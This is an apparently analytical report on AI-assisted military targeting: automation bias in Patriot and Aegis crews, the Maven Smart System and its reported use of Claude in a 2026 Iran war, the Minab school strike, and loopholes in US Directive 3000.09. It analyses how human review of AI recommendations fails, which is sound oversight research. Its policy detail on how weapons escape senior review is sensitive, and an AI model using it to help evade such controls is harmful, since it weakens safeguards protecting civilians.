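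In guidance from 2002, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, noting that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Crews trained largely through rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged them to trust it. When the system misclassified friendly aircraft in 2003, they had little preparation for questioning it.

The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. They can also automate jobs individually, with separate settings for sending identification queries to aircraft in a chosen area, labelling tracks, and clearing false tracks such as bad weather off the screen. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the identification equipment might be faulty and told them to get aircraft to the contact. But if time was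 short and no correct reply came, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy", so sailors who distrust their equipment are not necessarily slower to shoot.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita do not present the Navy's approach as the safe one, because the Vincennes was an Aegis ship. They describe that case as a failure to trust a working system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin go further and write that the crew rejected the computer's identification of an airliner. The Navy's inquiry supports a weaker claim, that the crew misread or ignored correct data.

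The comparison is persuasive about how organisations create habits, but it cannot show which approach causes fewer accidents, because it covers only two systems and a few disasters and does not count the errors that crews caught. The systems also faced different threats, and a Patriot crew under ballistic missile attack would have had less time for each track than a ship's crew watching an aircraft.

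An organisation can also cause over-reliance without any individual being biased. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give the example of a standing procedure that requires personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They also argue that early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected fighters, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. In their view, the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. Training operators to be more sceptical would not correct their superiors' decisions.

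### An illustration with 1,000 objects

A hypothetical example shows why a reviewer's habits matter so much. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are valid targets. It finds all 50 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 950, or about 48. The reviewer therefore receives about 98 flags, nearly half of them false, even though the detector correctly classified 95 percent of the non-targets.

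A reviewer who checks every flag and rejects 90 percent of the false ones approves about five false targets. An equally skilled reviewer who accepts 60 percent of the flags without checking them approves about 30, of which about 29 were never checked and one or two passed a check.

Checking also has drawbacks. Suppose each check takes two minutes, and reviewers mistakenly reject 10 percent of the valid targets they check. Any second reviewer checks only the targets the first approved and makes independent mistakes at the same rates.

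| Kind of review | False targets approved | Valid targets approved | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks every flag | about 5 | 45 | about 3¼ hours |
| One reviewer accepts 60 percent unchecked | about 30 | 48 | about 1¼ hours |
| Two independent reviewers check fully | fewer than 1 | 40 or 41 | about 5 hours |

The careless reviewer finishes soonest and approves the largest number of valid targets. A commander who measures speed and enemy losses will think this reviewer is the best. Only an investigation of what the strikes hit would reveal that the other 30 approved targets were invalid.

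The number of mistakes depends on how many targets are flagged as well as on the error rate. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If 5 percent of the approved targets were false in both cases, the human process would produce five mistakes a year and the AI system more than 900. The error rate might also rise with the AI system, because reviewers would have less time for each target. Shereshevsky himself fears that even lawful targets will become so plentiful that armies show less restraint.

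A reviewer's presence may also reassure people more than it should. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports that they trusted a system more if it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, had some human control and came under international oversight. The survey measured opinions and did not test whether they could find errors, but officers who trust a system because a person checks it need to know how carefully that person checks.

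### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training is an obvious remedy, and the West Point results are encouraging, but they do not show that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the comparison group, and were much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent. Their knowledge of AI did not predict who made errors once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introductory course could make people more reliant on AI, though they compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Practice at the job itself would probably help more, since the bird and hotel results suggest that people catch a machine's errors when they know the subject well.

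Showing users the machine's confidence has a weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that it made no significant difference to how well people and machines performed together. A confidence score can help only if it is accurate where troops use the system, and Maven's detectors lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar ground. If the score is wrong, troops might respond to it as the cadets did to a meaningless claim about testing.

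The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit. In 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more with AI that gave explanations, but they reported this benefit only in comparison with people working alone. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the difference between trust in officers and trust in software. It also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", according to the abstract, which Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026). This is welcome when the software is right, but when it is wrong, an explanation that makes people comfortable with it could remove a useful safeguard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support designs that make people verify the output themselves, and warn that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. On that view,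 the best explanation of a target is probably the original picture and the means to check it.

The effect of a forced delay is harder to judge, because neither the West Point nor the nine-country experiment tested one. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds increased time pressure but also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may explain little of the extra switching. A delay is also useless if the operator spends it looking at the same recommendation. Asking for the operator's own judgment before showing the machine's, as the West Point experiment did, uses the time better, although the researchers did not compare this with showing the advice first.

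A second reviewer helps a great deal in the table only because the two reviewers make independent mistakes. Real crews often share a screen, a briefing and a commander. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, and many people aboard the Vincennes could have read the altitude. For a review to be independent, the second person would have to see different evidence, or at least reach a judgment before learning the first person's. This is a sensible inference from the earlier failures, but it still needs a trial with military crews.

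The evidence for planting deliberate errors is indirect. If people check less when a machine is almost always right, planting some false targets should keep them more alert, and Lyell and Coiera's review gives this idea some support. Trainers could also use the planted errors to measure how many mistakes each reviewer catches, as the experiments at West Point and in Australia did. They would need to plant valid targets as well, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. A planted false target could reach a weapon, so it is safer to use them in exercises than in live operations.

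Dividing the work differently may help more than improving the final check. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and machines separate parts of a task, too few to draw a conclusion. By 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues had more cases, and combinations did better when the work was split, even when compared with the better performer working alone. They warn that this is a correlation that controlled experiments have to confirm. In targeting, a detector might search the video while a person judges what the people in it are doing, with no recommendation on the screen. This is closer to what Robert Work described than having a reviewer approve a list.

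The right amount of checking depends on how much harm the delay could do. In the table, checking every flag takes two hours longer than the careless review and loses three more valid targets. If those three are missile launchers about to fire, the delay may kill people on the reviewer's own side. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile does not have even two minutes to check it. But there is time for a second person to check a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years.

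## Maven as a targeting system, 2020–2026

Palantir's map prototype grew into the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find targets, choose weapons for them and pass on orders to strike. The detectors of 2017 are now one part of it. Its largest test came in the 2026 war with Iran, when US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the same day a US missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

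### From detectors to a workflow

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee that the detectors could search video quickly, but that this was not enough to speed up targeting (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Analysts had still been moving results between PowerPoint slides and eight unconnected screens, he said. Maven's engineers then worked alongside the troops, studied how they made decisions and built tools around those steps. Stanley runs the programme and was asking Congress to support it, but his account fits what happened in Somalia, where analysts gave up on a detector that worked badly with their existing computers.

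In May 2023 the Pentagon published a notice naming Palantir as the only suitable supplier of the system, for a $13 million contract (Poulson, 2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). Other companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, supply parts of the technology.

Maven is a decision-support system as long as people approve the targets. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that people are becoming too comfortable with this category. They expect software that combines sensor data and assigns weapons will soon select and engage targets without an operator, and they want the Pentagon to treat such software as an autonomous weapon system even though it runs only on a server.

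### One launcher, from picture to strike

Take a missile launcher on a truck, parked beside a warehouse, that a satellite has just photographed. Practice varies between headquarters, but the main steps are these:

1. A detector marks the truck on Maven's map. The map combines several kinds of data, which users can switch on and off, as Stanley showed in a demonstration quoted by Bivens, in *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*. An analyst decides whether the truck really is a launcher.
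2. An analyst decides to propose it as a target, which takes a few clicks. Other analysts check the intelligence about the warehouse and the people near it.
3. The software ranks the launcher against other targets and suggests a unit and a munition. Maven did both jobs in Iran, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A planner accepts the suggestion or chooses something else.
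4. A lawyer judges whether the attack would be lawful, and a commander decides whether to go ahead. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, describes these reviews in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026).
5. The software passes the order on. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, that it can connect the sensor to the weapon automatically once an operator has approved the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval over a phone or tablet link.

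People make at least five decisions about the launcher, so the machine is far from choosing whom to kill, but the later decisions depend on the earlier ones. If the analyst has mistaken a water tanker for a launcher, the lawyer will weigh the likely harm to civilians against the value of destroying a launcher, and even sound legal reasoning won't correct the mistake. If the attack uses a cruise missile, no pilot gets a chance to look at the truck before the strike.

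Planners can start at the third step when a building is already in the target database. An old naval base, for example, may be listed with coordinates and a description written years ago. No person or detector then has to look at a new image unless someone asks for a fresh check.

### What language models added

By 2023 Palantir was adding language models to its products. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude during the Iran war, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of the model.

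Accounts of Claude's role differ. In The Independent's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*, a source familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude said that it helps people get through large numbers of intelligence reports faster, and that humans still choose the targets. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the war's first day. Maven also has detectors, databases and ranking tools, so The Decoder may be attributing the whole system's output to Claude.

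The distinction between reading reports and choosing targets is less clear than the Independent's source suggests. If a model summarises 50 reports about a warehouse and leaves out the one that mentions families living there, the analyst chooses the target without seeing that evidence. A model can also find a report that a hurried analyst would never have opened. Outsiders cannot tell which happens more often.

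The models seem to have increased the possible pace of targeting. According to a review of Katrina Manson's book reposted by TechYes, an official told her that Maven had taken US forces from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models could raise this to 5,000. The 5,000 figure is what the system could handle, and nobody has shown that reviewers could keep up with it.

### Twenty people in place of 2,000

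The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which began testing the system in 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSET researcher Emelia Probasco reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting staff of some 2,000 from the Iraq war.

The saving is impressive even if the true figure was half as large, but the comparison covers only staff and output, so it doesn't measure how many wrong targets either group approved. The conditions also differed, because the older staff were fighting a war and the corps was running exercises.

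Such a saving could reduce the time available to review each target. If 2,000 people process 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, they can spend 24 person-hours on each target. Twenty people can spend about 14 minutes. Much of the difference was probably time spent copying data between systems, and losing that time does not weaken review. But some of the people copying the data would also have read it, and a count of staff does not distinguish time spent copying from time spent reading.

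According to 2024 data reported by Military Times, analysts recognised objects correctly about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions. These figures are old for this technology. In May 2026 Stanley said that AI could search large datasets faster and "often more accurately" than an analyst alone, but he gave no new percentages.

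A less accurate detector can still find more targets if it searches more images. Suppose that 100 tanks are spread evenly across a large set of images, and analysts have time to look at a tenth of them. At 84 percent accuracy, the analysts find about eight tanks. Maven searches every image and finds 60, along with an unknown number of false detections. This is a good reason to have the machine search and people check what it finds. But the arrangement also depends on people remaining better at recognition. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, combinations of people and AI beat the stronger partner mainly when the people were better than the AI. If Stanley is right that the machine is now often more accurate, a quick human check of the same image is less useful than it was in 2024.

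### The strikes of 2024 and permanent funding

On 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, in response to a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises a Bloomberg report from that month that US forces had been using Maven to identify targets in the Red Sea and elsewhere. These strikes were few compared with those of 2026, but they showed that the military would use Maven to choose what to bomb.

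The Independent and Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, later identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi as the first known civilian killed in a US airstrike that the military acknowledged AI had assisted (*Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war*, The Independent). The acknowledgement does not show that the software made a mistake about him.

In March 2026, during the Iran war, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. Every regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By May it had more than 50,000 users, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president. Stanley wanted to extend AI-enabled tools like it to more than three million people across the department.

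Feinberg also saw the software as the way to connect sensors and weapons across the services into the battle network that Robert Work had wanted to strengthen. Bondar and Mande are less sure that it can do this. They point out that Maven's designers built it for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or keeping thousands of drones out of each other's way, and that each service is still building its own network alongside it.

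### How long a person had for each target in Iran

Maven helped US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in about a month, and Stanley said that it had cut targeting time "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that synchronising targeting in the region had gone from taking weeks to taking hours. He was probably describing different steps, such as pairing a target with a weapon and agreeing a plan between headquarters. The claim about synchronising is more useful for judging human review, because a person cannot review much in seconds.

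Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of data but that people always made the final decision on targets. Fecteau likewise called it a misconception that people approved strikes in seconds without meaningful review. Neither man gave the number of reviewers or the time they spent. The reported pace does allow a rough calculation under different assumptions about staffing:

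| Assumed staffing, day and night | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 13,000 targets in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One person approves every target | 86 seconds each | 3.3 minutes each |
| 20 reviewers on duty, one per target | 29 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 20 reviewers on duty, two per target | 14 minutes each | 33 minutes each |
| 100 reviewers on duty, one per target | 2.4 hours | 5.5 hours |

The table's figures hold only if reviewers do nothing else and never take a break. The table also counts only the targets that US forces struck. If reviewers rejected one proposal in three, they had to look at 1,500 proposals to approve 1,000, which left 19 minutes for each instead of 29. At 5,000 targets a day, 20 reviewers would have less than six minutes for each.

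One commander could not have examined the 1,000 targets in the first row in any detail in a day, so either several people had the authority to approve them or one person approved them in groups. Both arrangements are compatible with Cooper's statement, so it matters what "the final decision" means. Approving a group can be reasonable, for example when ten of the targets are aircraft shelters at one airfield.

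The calculation cannot show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Planners had known many of the first day's targets for years and could have reviewed them before the war. The count may also include several aim points at one site. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, attributes the first day's 1,000 targets to a joint US and Israeli attack, whereas Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing The Washington Post, attributes them to the US military alone. More time would also have helped little if the reviewer relied on an out-of-date database entry.

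The pace did not win the war either. By July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The Third Offset's case for faster decisions had a similar weakness, because an army that decides quickly must still decide about the right things. This is a criticism of strategy, though, and Maven's designers could fairly reply that they were asked to produce targets.

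### The strike on the school in Minab

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of the base. Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

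There is little serious doubt that the missile was American. In March, US officials told several news organisations, including NPR, that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault (*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, NPR report published by OPB, 2026). Its conclusion matched satellite images and videos examined in The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. A precise strike damaged the school at about the same time as the attacks on the base.

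The evidence that the target data was out of date is nearly as strong. Officials and people familiar with the targeting told both The New York Times and The Washington Post (2026) that the school was probably still on the target list as a military site. Satellite images from 2015 and 2016 showed that the school had its own entrance. It was listed online as a school, and its playgrounds were visible from above. An error in the list would therefore explain the strike without assuming that anyone meant to hit a school or that the missile missed its target.

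In 2019 an analyst recorded that the site had changed, but the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards using images that were seven years old, and nobody updated the entry.

The events just before the strike are much less clear. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Semafor cited former officials who said that the site was a pre-selected target and that a further review could have taken place 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for one. Fecteau wrote that human operators "still validated the strike" with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. If they did, they missed the school's separate entrance, which even seven-year-old images should have shown. Semafor reported that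 reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones.

In July, three anonymous sources gave CNN a more damaging account. They said that the Pentagon's target-development software had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources believed that this contributed directly to the strike. The Pentagon has not confirmed their account. If they are right, this is the most direct evidence that the pace of the campaign led to deaths, because officials skipped an existing check to save time.

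The official inquiry should be able to settle this. Independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). A US official blamed the later delay on failures going back years in several layers of the system. That is plausible, given the history of the database entry, but the Pentagon had still published nothing by late November.

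Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. A UN mission later found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Whether AI contributed to the mistake

Most people who have spoken for the military, on or off the record, blame human error. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and the former officials who spoke to Semafor blamed data that people had failed to update. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that it looked like an accurate strike on coordinates somebody had supplied.

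Other accounts give the software a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and US officials cited in other reports listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of the CIA, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The inquiry had not published any findings when he gave this opinion.

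These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People may have left the wrong entry in the database, software may have put it forward, and a person may then have approved it. In that case, the software would have copied an old human mistake onto a new list, where it probably looked as reliable as the other entries, without misidentifying anything itself. There is no good evidence that Claude invented the target or that a detector mistook the school for something else.

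The approval may have been a case of automation bias. A reviewer who accepts a site because the system ranked it highly, without looking at a recent picture, makes the same error as Skitka's students. But the Vincennes is at least as close a comparison. Trusting an old database entry is much like trusting a colleague's report, and armies had that habit long before Maven.

The ignored warnings, if CNN's sources are right, were a case of the opposite problem, disuse. A warning about old data is easy to dismiss if it appears on hundreds of targets and most of them have not changed. Suppose 400 of 1,000 entries carry such a warning, and two of the 400 sites have become civilian buildings. A reviewer who clears the warnings without checking will be right 398 times. The reports do not say how many warnings there were in Iran, but this example shows why telling reviewers to be more sceptical of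 AI might have made no difference at Minab, where they needed to trust the warnings and have time to act on them.

### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted targeting under human control, because the software leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned about both software that identifies and recommends targets and weapons that fire by themselves.

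This was almost certainly the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a body of House members that investigates human rights and cannot pass legislation. The hearing's five witnesses were Feldstein, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None appeared for the Pentagon, so the military's case has to come from what its officers and officials said elsewhere.

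Two months later, Feldstein told O'Connor he thought the time for reviewing intelligence was so short that mistakes were certain. He also thought a single design flaw could have outsized effects now that software combined so much of the intelligence. His second point is stronger, because officers can add reviewers when time is short, but if every reviewer relies on one database, a fault in it affects them all.

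The military's answer concerns both responsibility and results. Fecteau argued that Army doctrine leaves the final approval with commanders, and that AI sorts information that would otherwise overwhelm them. He wrote that in earlier wars, too, a weapon could hit its coordinates perfectly when the intelligence behind them was wrong. But he feared that reviewers would increasingly confirm the model's reasoning when they should be challenging it, which is close to what the witnesses were saying. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also concluded that analysts have to know when to question the machine.

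Such tools could plausibly protect civilians. Before the Minab strike, for example, a program could have compared old and new images of every site on the list and flagged a new wall, a separate entrance or a playground. People rarely have time to do this for thousands of sites. A system that connected the analyst's 2019 note to the target database might also have prevented the strike, without any advance in AI.

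But someone has to ask for these features, and Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely do. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat that error faster. He worried less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

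The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the number of people who do that work. Senator Mark Kelly told Cooper at a hearing that Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had gone from ten people to one, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. The administration also wanted to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but Congress had required it by law, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted in the article, doubted that safeguards designed for counter-insurgency would work at the pace of a war with China. He may be right, but pace was also a problem on the first day in Iran, when one person could not have checked 1,000 targets for schools.

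There is still no evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, found that civilian harm increased after AI arrived in Somalia, where Maven's team first deployed its detectors. More strikes or looser rules of engagement could also have caused the increase, so the comparison does not prove that the detectors were responsible. It does count against the promise, made to Google's employees in 2018, that better detection would save lives. The Pentagon is best placed to test that promise because it has the records of what Maven proposed, what reviewers rejected and what the weapons hit.

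## The rewriting of US rules on autonomy and human judgment, 2023–2026

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a human in the loop. A weapon that selects its own targets can enter service if senior officials approve it. US officials often cite the directive to reassure people about AI in war. In June 2026 a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the same mistake about the 2012 version, after a four-star general and a news outlet had both made it.

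The Pentagon therefore did not need a new policy to build fully autonomous weapons. President Trump still ordered a rewrite of the existing policy in June 2026, a few months after his administration fell out with an AI supplier over such weapons. Meanwhile, senators were trying to write the existing rules into law.

### What the 2023 revision changed

In January 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the current public version of *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". The revision kept the standard of human judgment, the definition of an autonomous weapon, the two rounds of senior review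 and the waiver for urgent military need. In the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) pointed out that operators still had to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

According to Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, the most significant clarification is the definition of "specific target group." Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, which left the phrase undefined. The new version requires a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla, and excludes a general class, such as one model of tank. This settles the question raised by Robert Work's story about the carrier Lexington, because a weapon sent out with a list of ship types is autonomous under the definition, and a lawyer can no longer easily argue otherwise.

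Other additions made the policy stricter. Autonomous weapons must now keep to a geographic area as well as a time limit, and reviewers must check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. An approved weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The armed services must keep monitoring weapons after fielding them. A new working group advises on reviews, and officials buying a weapon without a review must record why it does not need one. Before 2023, according to Scharre, a weapon could go through the whole purchasing process without anybody having to ask whether it needed a review.

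In some places the revision loosened the rules. The 2012 directive called for measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, and the revision changed this to "sufficient confidence" that they would. Automatic defences were previously exempt from the senior review only if people were on site and could shut them down by hand. The exemption now extends to base defences supervised remotely over a network, and a new one covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense pointed out that a remote supervisor who loses the connection may be unable to stop a mistaken launch like those of the Patriot batteries in 2003. Waivers are also easier to request, because any one of the senior officials can now do so without the others.

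### A drone that hunts radar trucks

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a valley for up to an hour looking for one model of enemy radar truck, and dives into any it finds. Engineers can build and fly prototypes without a senior review because, as Horowitz told reporters, the directive does not cover the science and technology phase. The review comes when the programme is ready for formal development.

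A flow chart in the directive helps officials decide whether the drone needs a review. They first ask whether an earlier approval covers it or whether it will only ever be semi-autonomous. Neither applies, because the drone looks for a type of truck and nobody selects the individual trucks. Officials then ask whether it defends crewed bases or vehicles against fast or massed attacks, defends uncrewed ones, or uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The drone hunts radars and does none of these, so it needs the review.

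The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design to verify that the drone can stay within the valley and the hour, and that it will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot. They also check how it avoids other vehicles and require a test plan, a plan for following the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

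If they approve, the Army can develop the drone. Before troops get it, the three officials review it again, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research. This time they look at test results, including how the drone performs against an enemy trying to fool it. By then, engineers must show that they can quickly reprogram the drone if it acts in unintended ways, and lawyers must finish their review.

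The officials must also verify that the displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise appropriate judgment. For this drone, the important judgment comes before launch, when a commander decides whether the valley might contain civilian trucks that look like the target. The Army could describe 20 imaginary valleys to its commanders, put civilian lookalikes in five of them, and count how often the commanders launch in those five. The directive would allow this test but does not require it. It requires the head of research to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the machine, but sets no such thresholds for the commander.

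Among the Pentagon's rules on AI, this requirement probably comes closest to measuring the quality of human judgment. Small changes to the drone are enough to avoid it:

| Version of the drone | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks any radar truck of that model in the valley | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| It shows the trucks to an operator and attacks the one the operator selects | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
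| It escorts an uncrewed supply truck and fires at vehicles that threaten it, while an operator supervises | Supervised autonomous weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle | No |
| It has no warhead and reports the trucks to software that recommends strikes | Unarmed aircraft, and software that may not be part of a weapon | No, and the directive may not apply at all |

The escort exemption looks like the biggest gap. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as protecting it. The exemption covers only strikes on equipment, but equipment such as a tank can have people inside. It also doesn't require the incoming attack to be fast or massed, a condition that still applies to crewed bases and ships.

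Even the version that hunts radars might avoid the senior review through an urgent-need waiver. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how strict the process is in practice. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, and in January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether that was still true.

### Software that only recommends targets

Software that recommends targets still does not always need the senior review. A program that runs on a server and sends suggestions to a headquarters is probably not a weapon system, so the directive does not apply to it. If the software is part of a weapon but an operator chooses the targets, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the review, although its designers must still follow the general rules on testing, displays and training.

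Limiting the directive to weapons made some sense in 2012, when the Pentagon was mainly worried about a weapon attacking the wrong thing after launch. If the directive covered every program that affects a strike, three of the Pentagon's busiest officials would have to review databases and mapping tools. But a program that makes a wrong recommendation can kill as many people as a weapon that selects the wrong target. The missile that hit the school in Minab seems to have struck where it was aimed, so a rule about what weapons do after launch would not have prevented the children's deaths.

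The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles cover such software, but they include nothing like the directive's two rounds of approval or its required demonstration.

By 2026 the definition of an autonomous weapon was under debate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions should be updated because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. Bondar and Mande's proposal to classify some targeting software as an autonomous weapon system would bring more programs under review, but officials would have to decide how much influence a program must have to qualify. If a program ranks 500 targets and the operator has time to consider only the first 20, the operator formally makes the choice, but the program has effectively excluded the other 480.

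### Human Rights Watch and the officials

Human Rights Watch welcomed the new geographic limits in 2023 but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. The organisation wanted a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans neither, and Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

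Some of Human Rights Watch's objections to the directive's wording are weaker than they first appear. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which the 2012 version defined as force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 version refers instead to force used "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch feared that this would exclude civilians harmed by an attack on something else, but an official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The official seems to have the better case, because the definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase Human Rights Watch left out when it quoted the definition. However, what counts as unacceptable depends partly on the commander's own intent, so the definition still gives the military a lot of discretion.

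The revision also removed several uses of "control", a word US diplomats had long resisted at the United Nations. The official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch argued that control was the better word because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to use it. Much of the substance survived, since the directive still requires designers to let trained operators switch functions off and to protect weapons from interference. But a policy that mentions only judgment makes it easier to accept a weapon that no one can stop after launch, because a person can still exercise judgment before launching it.

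Human Rights Watch had a stronger case when it criticized vagueness and secrecy. The directive still does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate, and the Pentagon would not disclose whether any weapon had been through the review. Officials could reasonably keep a weapon's details secret, but it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing that the Pentagon had, for example, conducted four reviews and granted two waivers.

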